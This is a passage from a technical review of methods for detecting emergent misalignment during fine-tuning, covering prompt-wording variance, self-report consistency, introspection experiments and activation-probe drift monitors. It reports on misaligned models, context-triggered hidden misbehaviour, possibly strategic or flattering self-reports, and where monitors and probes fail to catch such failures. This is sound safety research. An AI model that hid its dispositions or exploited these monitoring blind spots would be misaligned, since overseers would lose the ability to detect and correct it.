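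The bottom row of the table shows why the researcher must subtract sampling noise. With five answers per prompt, the even model will by chance produce one violation on some prompts and none on others. This adds apparent variance between prompts equal to the average within-prompt variance divided by five, which is 0.0475/5 = 0.0095. For the patchy model it is 0.025/5 = 0.005. In practice, the researcher computes r(1 − r)/(n − 1) for each prompt, where r is the observed violation rate over n answers, then averages this over the prompts and subtracts the result from the observed variance between prompts.

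Even the corrected intraclass correlation can rise with the violation rate when the effect of wording on the odds of a violation stays the same. Suppose half the wordings have nine times the odds of a violation that the other half have. When the overall rate is 1 per cent, the two groups have rates of about 0.2 and 1.8 per cent, and the intraclass correlation is 0.006. When the overall rate is 10 per cent, their rates are about 2.3 and 17.7 per cent, and the correlation is 0.065. To avoid this, a researcher can instead estimate and track how much the wording changes the logarithm of the odds.

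None of these corrections helps much when violations are very rare, which is when a warning would be most useful. If the even model's rate were 1 per cent, ten wordings with five answers each would produce no violations about 61 per cent of the time. The measured variance would then be zero, as it could easily be for a patchy model too. Scores from 0 to 100 preserve more information than yes/no verdicts, but they have a milder form of the same problem, because the variance cannot exceed m(100 − m) when the average score is m.

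### How wording and context affect misaligned models

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of small changes to a prompt in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They added random tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used to test for emergent misalignment, using 200 such perturbations. They sampled 30 answers to each altered prompt from four fine-tuned models of 27 to 32 billion weights. GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers from 0 for benign to 100 for clearly evil. The average score ranged over 51.5 points in the least sensitive model and 74.1 in the most sensitive.

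Sampling noise could account for much of the reported spread if that spread is the gap between the highest and lowest average scores across versions of a question. If half the answers to a question score 0 and half score 100, an average over 30 answers has a standard deviation of about 9 points. Across 200 versions, the highest and lowest averages would then differ by about 50 points even if the random endings had no effect.

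Li and colleagues' other results are better evidence that wording has a real effect. They recorded the models' internal activations on 822 other prompts before the harmful fine-tuning, and used them to fit a direction that predicts how evil the fine-tuned model's answers will be. The same direction predicted which altered versions of the eight questions would score higher. In the three models tested, the average rank correlations were 0.53 to 0.75 for random endings and 0.33 to 0.42 for paraphrases. Chance differences in score would not be predictable like this. However, the correlations are between averages of groups of prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

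Changes to the context can have much larger effects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They trained at least three models for each mixture and asked each of the eight questions 100 times. Misalignment stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. They then added a system prompt (an instruction that applies to the whole conversation) telling the model to put its answer inside a Python template. With this prompt and only 20 per cent insecure code, the rates were 22.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1.

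Changing the topic of the prompt had a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Neither change counts as a rewording under the strict rule, because one alters the answer format and the other alters the subject. A series restricted to true paraphrases could therefore have missed both failures, showing a low rate and a low V_wording. It makes sense to treat context as a fifth source of variance, with its own fixed set of system prompts and formats. Some of these should resemble the latest training data, because the hidden misalignment appeared in contexts that did.

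The choice of scenarios can also hide a failure. If a model misbehaves on a tenth of all possible questions, a random sample of eight will include none of those questions 43 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues found that misaligned answers were more common on prompts closer to the harmful training data in the original model's representations. The correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the evilness of the answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. V_scenario therefore depends partly on how far the chosen scenarios are from the training data.

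The kind of misbehaviour can also change while the average stays the same. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested 104 fine-tuned models on the eight questions and on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception and discrimination. They measured each behaviour's increase as a share of the largest possible increase. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A monitor should therefore keep the results for each type of scenario as well as the average.

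Copies of the same training run can also differ. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 ten times, with different random seeds, on data containing answers that matched Hitler's biography. The training included a system prompt that presented these answers as role-play. When they later used the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never gave their name as Hitler, while others did so up to 90 per cent of the time. This spread between copies would be the closest to Masuda's measurement, but they measured it only in finished models, so they can't tell whether it grew before the behaviour appeared.

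### Readings across checkpoints

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) measured misalignment repeatedly while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful financial advice, then sound advice, then harmful advice again. At every 25th checkpoint they sampled 50 answers to each of the eight questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The misalignment rate jumped soon after the harmful advice began. It fell sharply after about 40 examples of sound advice and stayed low even when the harmful advice returned.

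This apparent immunity depended on answer length. The sound advice was much longer than the harmful advice, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw one at about step 200 of the first phase, but the misalignment rate did not change at that point, and the turn did not recur in later phases.

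Rao and colleagues used one wording per question, so they measured how the rate changed but not V_wording. Li and colleagues used many wordings, but only on finished models. Domingues and colleagues included a field for paraphrases in their dataset format but left testing with paraphrases to future work. None of these studies measured V_wording at successive checkpoints, so none provides a lead time for it.

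The missing experiment would be fairly small. A researcher could repeat the financial-advice runs with ten rewordings of each of the eight questions and ten answers to each rewording, for a total of 800 answers per checkpoint, twice as many as Rao and colleagues sampled. Runs on sound advice of matched length would show how often the measure gives a false alarm. If V_wording is a precursor, violations should first appear on a few wordings while the average rate is still low, then spread to the rest. The harder test is whether V_wording at one checkpoint predicts the violation rate at later checkpoints better than the current rate does. If it doesn't, a developer could get an equally good warning by asking more questions in a single wording.

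## Consistency of what a model says about itself

Self-description is attractive to monitor because asking a model whether it is harmful takes far fewer answers than waiting for it to do something harmful. However, "consistency" can mean that a model's self-descriptions agree across differently worded questions, across checkpoints, or with its behaviour, and a model can have any one of these without the others.

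### Three series under one name

Suppose a developer is fine-tuning a model on financial choices and wants to know whether it is becoming more willing to gamble. The developer scores every answer from 0 to 1, reverses the score for questions where a high score would mean less willingness to gamble, and averages repeated samples. Let a(t, q, w) be the average score at checkpoint t for question q in wording w, and let A(t, q) be the average of a(t, q, w) over wordings.

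Wording agreement compares answers within one checkpoint:

wording agreement = 1 − average of |a(t, q, w) − a(t, q, v)|

The average is over all questions and all pairs of wordings w and v, such as "Do you prefer risk or safety?" and "Would you rather take a chance or play safe?"

Checkpoint agreement compares each answer with the one from the previous checkpoint:

checkpoint agreement = 1 − average of |A(t, q) − A(t − 1, q)|

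For example, the developer could ask "How willing are you to take risks, from 0 to 100?" after step 100 and again after step 110.

The prediction gap compares self-description with behaviour:

prediction gap = average of |p(t, i) − y(t, i)|

Here p is the rate the model predicts for itself in situation i, and y is the rate the developer then measures. The question might be "Out of 100 choices between a sure £50 and an even chance of £100, how often would you gamble?"

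Now let the model's actual rate of gambling rise from 20 to 80 per cent between two checkpoints.

| | Self-description stays at 20 | Self-description moves from 20 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Checkpoint agreement | 1 | 0.4 |
| Prediction gap after the change | 0.6 | 0 |

Wording agreement misses the change in both cases. Checkpoint agreement reveals the change only if the self-description also changes, while the prediction gap reveals it only if the self-description stays the same. Calculating the gap also requires measuring the behaviour itself, so it can't replace a behavioural test. Self-description can warn in advance only through a change in the model's answers.

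The developer should ask the model to predict its behaviour in one conversation and measure that behaviour in another, since a model can match its behaviour to what it has just written. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that the link between self-reported and actual sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) disappeared when the two were measured in separate sessions, though the link for honesty about confidence remained.

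### Answers that are consistent and false

A model's statements about itself can be consistent and still be wrong. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often Llama-3.3-70B abandoned a correct exam answer when a user pushed back. The rate varied between subjects, but when asked how often it would do this, the model answered 0 per cent for every subject, which was wrong for at least some of them. A time series of such answers would show perfect agreement even if the model's behaviour changed.

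A model's answers to a questionnaire can be consistent without matching how people rate its behavior. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models 300 items about habits such as hedging and over-refusing, 30 times each. The items formed five scales with reliabilities of at least 0.93 out of 1. But when 151 people rated a sample of the models' answers to ordinary prompts, the average correlation between self-description and rating was 0.09. For caution, the trait with the most reliable human ratings, the correlation was −0.14. Only verbosity had a moderate correlation, at 0.40, and its confidence interval included zero.

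Blandfort and Pawar studied twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine behavioural tests, including discrimination, reward hacking and lying under pressure. They asked each model to predict how often it would show the tested behaviour in each situation. The average correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04, and it rose to 0.24 when the model could see the exact test questions. The frontier models were not detectably better than the small ones at predicting their own behaviour.

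These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to use self-reports as measurements, but they compare different models or situations at one time, so they don't settle whether self-reports are useful for monitoring a model over time. A model that misjudges how often it does something could still change its answer when its behaviour changes.

### Why self-description might change early

The argument for using a model's self-descriptions as an early warning is that fine-tuning on a narrow task can alter a general disposition that ordinary requests seldom bring out. A question about the model's character directly concerns that disposition, so the answer could change while harmful outputs are still too rare to notice.

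A model's self-description can give early warning only if the underlying disposition changes before ordinary outputs do. This can happen. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, models that looked almost harmless on standard questions often misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data. The self-description must also depend on the disposition, and respond to a smaller change in it than ordinary outputs do. But *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were less aware of their own behaviour when it appeared only after a trigger. Self-reports may therefore be least accurate for the hidden failures where a developer would most want them.

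### Behaviours that nobody described to the model

There is decent evidence that a model's description of itself can depend on what it has learned. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it, and the models could then describe the behaviour. This ability is called behavioural self-awareness.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the set-ups on open models. Gemma-2-9B learned to prefer gambles to guaranteed rewards, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B learned to write insecure code, and Gemma-2-27B learned a game in which it steers a partner into saying a secret word. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers matched the training 100 per cent of the time for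 gambling, 82 per cent for code, and 72 and 68 per cent for the two secret words.

Adding one fixed vector to a model's internal activations produced similar shares, which suggests a fairly simple mechanism. If fine-tuning pushes the model towards "risk" in general, the same push could change both its choices and the word it picks to describe itself, and the description would have no obvious reason to change first.

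The vectors for gambling and insecure code were also nearly unrelated. A vector from one task produced the matching self-description on the other only 10 to 22 per cent of the time. A developer who asks a model only about risk could therefore miss that it has learned to write insecure code, and would need to ask about each kind of behaviour.

### Misaligned models that call themselves harmful

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) studied emergent misalignment by fine-tuning three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on correct answers or secure code.

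To measure harmfulness, they collected ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and kept the answer to each prompt that GPT-4.1 scored as most harmful. To measure self-description, they asked each model to place itself on six pairs of traits, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. The models answered by choosing a word, giving a number, using a rating scale, or replying to an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one trait in the pair.

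On a scale where 1 is fully misaligned, the average self-rating over the six pairs rose from 0.04 in the original models to 0.53 after the harmful fine-tuning, then fell to 0.19 after realignment. The answers therefore changed in the right direction both times. Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. However, the two training sets gave rather different results.

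| | Misaligned | Realigned |
|---|---|---|
| Measured harmfulness, trivia | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Self-rated harmfulness, trivia | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Measured harmfulness, code | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Self-rated harmfulness, code | 0.36 | 0.23 |

In the code models, self-rated and measured harmfulness both fell by a little over a third. In the trivia models, self-rated harmfulness fell by 77 per cent, but measured harmfulness fell by only 39 per cent. The levels aren't directly comparable, because the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten answers, but the difference between the two falls is large. A developer who relied on the trivia models' self-ratings would have thought the repair far more complete than it was. The gap was largest in the two smaller models.

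One possible explanation is that training on wrong trivia answers teaches a model to answer questions wrongly, including questions about itself. For a model trained to be harmless, "harmful" is the wrong answer. Training on correct answers would then restore the answer "harmless" even if the behaviour had not recovered. The code data don't teach a model to answer questions wrongly, so the code results are probably better evidence of self-awareness, though they show a smaller effect. The realignment result may also depend on the data used, since Rao and colleagues found that superficial properties of the training examples strongly affect whether misalignment reverses.

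Vaugrante and colleagues tested three stages and took no measurements between them, so their results show that self-ratings and behaviour change over the same fine-tuning run, but not which changed first.

### What introspection experiments add

For a self-report to give a warning, it should change because the model's internal state has changed. Lindsey (2026) calls this grounding and tests it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. In one trial, he subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters, then added the difference to Claude Opus 4.1's activations during an unrelated conversation. The model reported an injected thought about loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and injection strength,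 and Lindsey writes that failures of introspection "remain the norm".

Later experiments narrow the claim. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt steered the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, which suggests that they detect something unusual but cannot identify its source. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect an injection but could not reliably name the concept, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

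A model's general sense that something is unusual may not be useful for monitoring the effects of fine-tuning. An injection briefly disturbs the model's ordinary state, but fine-tuning changes that state, so the model may have nothing left to compare itself with.

The signal can also be too weak to show up in sampled answers. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that an injection raised the probability of answering "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent under the default prompt, although better prompts brought accuracy as high as 84 per cent. A developer would need to sample about 39,000 answers in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level. A developer with access to the model's output probabilities can read the difference directly. If a model's self-description changes before its behaviour does, these probabilities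 are a plausible place to look for the early change, but a fair comparison would also measure behaviour by the probability of a harmful answer rather than a count of harmful answers.

### The order of change across checkpoints

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) measured self-reports at successive checkpoints in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, and found that the self-reports lagged behind the behaviour. They invented 100 pairings of a character with a type of product, such as Gregor Samsa with washing machines, and randomly set how heavily the character weighed each feature, such as noise or price. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on the characters' behalf without showing it these weights. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it had weighed each feature.

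| Training step | Correlation of choices with the hidden preferences | Correlation of self-report with choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

By step 1,000 the model had largely learned the behaviour but could not yet describe it. Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes layer by layer and found that the later checkpoint relied on layers five or six places earlier in the network. They suggest that a model can report a preference only once it has stored that preference in early enough layers for its existing verbal mechanisms to use.

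The delay is not universal. In Gemma-4-31B, reports either became accurate at the same time as choices or stayed poor. When Qwen3-32B could reason before answering, its reports did not collapse early in training, though this result comes from a single run. Atkinson and colleagues did not report that self-description changed before choices in either case.

These preferences were harmless and belonged to fictional characters, so the order could differ for emergent misalignment, which may change how a model presents itself more directly. No comparable series from a model that is becoming misaligned seems to have appeared yet. For now, the only direct evidence on timing points to a lagging or concurrent indicator.

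### Three objections and how far the replies go

Developers train models directly on how to describe themselves, so a model's answers about itself may reflect little besides that training. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) compared 67 open models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Scores for describing oneself as warm, absorbed and finding meaning in things rose in 62 of them, by 0.20 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate group of 41 models, scores from reworded questionnaires correlated at 0.84, and scores taken eight months apart correlated at 0.93. Developers should therefore expect trained-in answers to be highly consistent, whether or not they are true.

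Trained-in answers can still change. The code and trivia data that Vaugrante and colleagues used weren't about the model, yet they changed its self-ratings a great deal. A developer can at least mark the training steps that included self-descriptions and discount changes there. Another way is to bypass the usual answers. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), researchers built many models with known behaviours and trained one small add-on to make each model report its own. A developer could attach the same add-on to every checkpoint, though it might become less accurate as the weights move away from those it was trained on.

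A second worry is that a model asked about itself simply repeats what people have written about AI. Blandfort and Pawar have the strongest evidence for this. The model's answers about "you" had a correlation of 0.24 with its behaviour, compared with 0.28 for its answers about "capable AI agents in general" and 0.35 for other models' answers about themselves. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, lowering predicted rates of harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points.

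Self-reports can't all be copied text, because nobody had written down the random preferences that Qwen3-32B eventually reported. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour also predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) goes further, claiming that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies. Part of the disagreement may come from what the model has to predict. In *Looking Inward*, it predicts a property of its answer to one prompt, which it might work out by partly computing that answer. Monitoring requires a rate over many situations, which no single computation contains. Asking the same question about AI in general at every checkpoint would be a useful control, because general knowledge is a less likely explanation if only the answer about the model itself changes.

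Finally, a model may answer strategically, especially if it recognises that it is being tested. A model that hides its dispositions would produce the same flat series as one with nothing to hide, so steady answers offer no reassurance. But if a model starts to describe itself as harmful, it is going against both its training and the usual bias towards flattering self-descriptions, which is reason enough to run behavioural tests at once.

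## Drift in probe readings and internal representations

A developer with access to a model's weights can record its activations instead of relying on its descriptions of itself. Activations are the several thousand numbers that each layer computes for every token as the model processes a prompt, so they are available before the model produces any output. If fine-tuning alters a general disposition before it alters many answers, the change might appear in the activations first. In the most thorough test so far, however, an alarm based on activations usually came at the same checkpoint as the failure.

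### From contrasting prompts to a drift reading

To track a trait such as harmlessness, a researcher first needs a direction in activation space that represents it. Nghiem and colleagues wrote five system prompts that tell a model to be harmless and five that tell it to disregard safety. They combined each one with the same 30 questions, such as "Is it ever okay to lie?", and recorded the activations at the last token before the model would begin its answer. This gave 150 activation vectors on each side. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the averages of the two sets, the trait direction is

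d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where ‖ ‖ means length, so d has length 1. Both sides use the same questions, so the effect of the questions largely cancels out and the effect of the instructions remains.

To take a reading, they ran each checkpoint on 115 neutral prompts, which cover technical, ethical, emotional, casual and adversarial topics without mentioning the traits. If h(k) is the average activation at checkpoint k, then

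reading s(k) = h(k) · d

drift Δs(k) = s(k) − s(0)

They divided the drift by the length of h(0), because typical activations differ about eightyfold in size between models.

Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of several thousand. Let the trait direction d be (0.6, 0.8), and let the average activation move from (3, 4) to (3, 2.5). The reading falls from 5 to 3.8, so the drift is −1.2, or −0.24 after dividing by the original length of 5. If the average moves from (3, 4) to (7, 1) instead, it moves more than three times as far, but the reading stays at 5 because drift along a trait direction doesn't measure movement at right angles to it.

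Whether a reading detects drift can also depend on the layer it comes from. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a model fine-tuned on insecure code with the aligned model it came from. Their activations were similar in the early layers and diverged only in the deeper ones, so a reading from an early layer could have missed the change.

Nghiem and colleagues used a steering test to choose the layer. They added or subtracted the trait direction in the activations while the model wrote an answer, and GPT-5-mini judged whether the trait became more or less visible. A direction with no effect would score about 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. The chosen layers scored from 0.52 for Mistral 7B to 0.69 for LLaMA 3.1 8B. The confidence interval for Mistral includes 0.5, so there is little evidence that its directions control the traits. A monitor can still work without such control if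 its readings change when the behaviour does.

### A frozen probe or a refitted one

A trait direction is a simple probe, a function that reads a property from a model's internal state. Nghiem and colleagues extracted their directions once, before fine-tuning, and kept them fixed. The model may later represent the trait differently, in which case the fixed direction would no longer measure it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a fixed probe's score can fall while the undesired behaviour persists.

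*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often probes become less accurate after a model is updated. Duan trained probes on two models to detect properties such as harmful requests and private information, updated the models in various ways, and tested the unchanged probes. Duan scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the full set of weights, the probe lost at least 0.05 AUROC in 43 per cent of cases. When the add-on was trained on a model with compressed weights, the figure was 54 per cent. Compression without fine-tuning caused a loss that large in only about 2 per cent of cases.

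In another study, probes remained much more reliable. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each, one trained on a stronger model's reasoning and the other the developer's chat model. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the change in AUROC ranged only from −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC.

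The prompts explain part of the difference. Tsatsos used the XSTest prompt set, and Duan's XSTest probe was also the most stable of the four, with a large drop in only 8 per cent of cases. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that XSTest probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) after LoRA fine-tuning of a model with 3 billion weights. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe will stay accurate after the next round of training.

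Probes trained on the same checkpoint can differ in how much performance they lose on later checkpoints. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes during pretraining to predict a model's performance on tasks. Of the probes trained at step 200,000, one type kept an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, while another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

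Refitting the probe at every checkpoint can restore its accuracy, but readings from differently fitted probes can't form one series because they have no common scale. In Duan's experiments, refitting recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction. Suppose the average activation has length 10 and lies at right angles to the probe's original direction, so the reading is 0. In the worst case, refitting turns the probe directly towards the average activation. A turn of 30 degrees would then raise the reading to 5, although the activation hasn't changed. That increase is half the activation's length, about as large as the drifts that dangerous fine-tuning produces.

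A developer can instead keep the frozen probe as the series and record changes in the representation separately. For the second record, *RefusalGuard* (2026) uses

subspace drift = 1 − ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖∗ / k

B₀ and Bₜ each contain k directions related to refusal, B₀ from the start and Bₜ from time t. The norm adds the cosines of the angles between the two sets, and the result is 1 minus the average cosine. It is 0 if the sets span the same space and 1 if they are at right angles. A single direction that turns by 30 degrees gives 0.13.

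### What re-validation can check

The simplest check on a frozen probe is to retest it on labelled examples at every checkpoint, but AUROC can miss the shifts a drift series measures, because it depends only on how the examples rank and stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. In Tsatsos's base models, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sound harmful. In the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 per cent. AUROC changed by no more than 0.042, so the probes still separated the examples about as well, but their scores were no longer comparable with those from the base models.

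Repeating the steering test shows whether the direction still affects behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that trait directions extracted from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B still steered the finished model, although the directions had kept changing since. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) also found that directions continue to drift after they take on a recognisable meaning. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a direction has stayed the same. It also doesn't show how much of the trait a given reading represents.

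It also helps to check what activates a probe. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one frozen dictionary of features to every checkpoint, measures how much each feature's average activation changes, and then identifies the tokens that activate a feature most strongly. If those tokens are line breaks or mathematical symbols, the drift probably reflects formatting.

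Ways of repairing a probe that work for classifying single requests may be unsuitable for measuring drift. Duan fitted a linear map that converts a model's new activations back into its old ones on the same prompts, then applied the frozen probe. This needed no labels and worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. But if a developer fitted such a map on the neutral prompts, it would remove most of the average movement that a drift monitor is supposed to detect, and a map with an adjustable offset would remove all of it.

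*Relative Representations* instead describes each activation by its relation to the activations for a fixed set of reference inputs. On a 7-billion-weight model, probes using these descriptions lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average, although they also used six layers, which may account for part of the gain. The same objection could apply to these probes, because a shift that affects the reference inputs and the test prompts equally may disappear from the relative descriptions.

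### The seven-trait monitor

Nghiem and colleagues extracted directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA on 1,000 examples at a time, with three random seeds per dataset and 13 checkpoints per run.

The researchers calibrated the monitor on four datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, mathematics problems, and a mostly harmless mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests. For each model, they fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate a checkpoint's misalignment rate from its seven drift values. The monitor raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds the 6 per cent danger threshold.

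The test used three other datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice and the evil number sequences. It covered 36 runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8 per cent) and falsely flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0 per cent). The monitor's AUROC was 0.989.

| What the monitor reads | Missed (%) | False alarms (%) | AUROC |
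|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.989 |
| One "evil" persona direction | 3.7 | 25.5 | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of drift found from the data | 18.0 | 2.0 | 0.957 |
| Main axis of trait drift only | 18.9 | 4.8 | 0.939 |
| Total size of activation drift | 24.0 | 2.0 | 0.959 |
| 256 features learned by a small network | 31.8 | 19.9 | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 | 0.763 |
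| Total size of the LoRA weight change | 50.2 | 16.7 | 0.760 |

The choice of directions matters. The same kind of random forest missed 36.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humour and formality, and 43.9 per cent when it used seven random directions. The fitting method matters too. A linear model using the same seven traits missed 16.6 per cent and had a false-alarm rate of 21.1 per cent.

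The false-alarm rate would be higher in a harder test, because 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints come from the evil-number runs, which never became dangerous and drifted little. All five false alarms came from the other 95 checkpoints, where the rate was about 5 per cent.

The trait names also shouldn't be taken too literally. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility were enough to reproduce the full monitor's decisions, and honesty alone missed only 2.8 per cent. The traits that mattered most differed between models. The honesty reading therefore helps estimate the misalignment rate, but a fall in it doesn't show that the model is lying more.

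The results do not seem to depend on a single behavioural test. Nghiem and colleagues checked the alarms against a separate set of 140 safety prompts that used a different grader and scoring rule, and the safe or dangerous labels agreed for 96.4 per cent of checkpoints. When Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the answers from the final checkpoints, it gave the same label as GPT-4o in all 36 runs.

The monitor depends on having dangerous runs in its calibration data. Nghiem and colleagues refitted it without any of the harmful-advice datasets, then tested it on them. It missed 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints when the calibration data included a dataset that encourages reckless sports, and 68 per cent when that dataset was also removed. A random forest averages the rates in its calibration data, so it can't predict a rate above the highest one there. In two of the models, no remaining calibration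 checkpoint exceeded 6 per cent, so the monitor could never raise an alarm. This seriously limits its use for detecting a kind of failure that nobody has produced before.

### How early the alarm comes

Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. The alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6 per cent in 4 of these 24, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in 4. The mean lead time was 0.4 steps and the median was 0.

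Nghiem and colleagues report lead times from −10 to +20 steps. With readings every ten steps, only one set of lead times fits all these figures:

| Lead time | Runs |
|---|---|
| +20 steps | 1 |
| +10 steps | 3 |
| 0 | 16 |
| −10 steps | 4 |

This also explains the monitor's errors. The four checkpoints it missed are the four cases where the alarm came one reading late. The five false alarms were the early warnings, since all five occurred in runs that later became dangerous. A monitor that classified every checkpoint correctly would have had a lead time of zero in every run, so a high classification score doesn't indicate a good forecast.

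All four early alarms came from the risky financial advice runs, three in LLaMA and one in Qwen. The average lead was 10 steps for LLaMA and 3.3 for Qwen. The early alarms might reflect a real precursor in one setting, but with three runs per model they might also be chance.

The moment of failure is uncertain because each misalignment rate came from at most 72 answers, and 5 misaligned answers were enough to cross the threshold. If all 72 count, a checkpoint with a true rate of 4 per cent has about a 16 per cent chance of being labelled dangerous, and one with a true rate of 9 per cent has about a 21 per cent chance of being labelled safe. These errors could easily move the recorded crossing by one reading, so a lead or lag of ten steps in a single run is weak evidence of which change came first.

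The monitor is therefore mainly a concurrent indicator, as Nghiem and colleagues describe it. Their result doesn't rule out an earlier signal in the activations, because they fitted the random forest to the current misalignment rate. A researcher could test for one more directly with the same data by fitting the drift values to the misalignment rate 20 steps later and checking whether they predict it better than the current rate does.

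A concurrent indicator can still save effort. For each reading, the model only has to process 115 prompts, while a behavioural test requires it to write 72 answers, which a grader then checks twice each. However, calibrating the monitor for one model took 12 training runs with behavioural tests at every checkpoint. Compared with testing every checkpoint directly, the monitor saves behavioural tests only after more than 12 further runs in a similar setting.

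### Drift without misalignment

A simpler method would be to measure how far the model has moved and raise an alarm when that distance passes a threshold. Across the calibration runs, a single axis accounted for 78.6 per cent of the variation in trait drift. Movement along it mainly meant lower readings for harmlessness and helpfulness and a higher reading for power-seeking.

But the distance along this axis can be misleading. Two LLaMA runs both reached a distance of about 0.49, but the one trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 4.0 per cent, while the one trained on subtly wrong advice had a rate of 29.2 per cent. The runs had different profiles across the seven traits, and different profiles can give the same distance. For example, if the axis gives two traits weights of 0.8 and 0.6, changes of (−0.4, −0.3) and (−0.1, −0.7) both come to −0.5.

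Harmless training also moves the representations. In a separate experiment, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the models on either reckless or safety-conscious answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. The safe answers produced 72 per cent as much drift as the reckless ones in LLaMA and 65 per cent as much in Qwen. The final misalignment rate was at most 0.5 per cent after the safe answers, compared with 7.4 to 26.4 per cent after the reckless ones.

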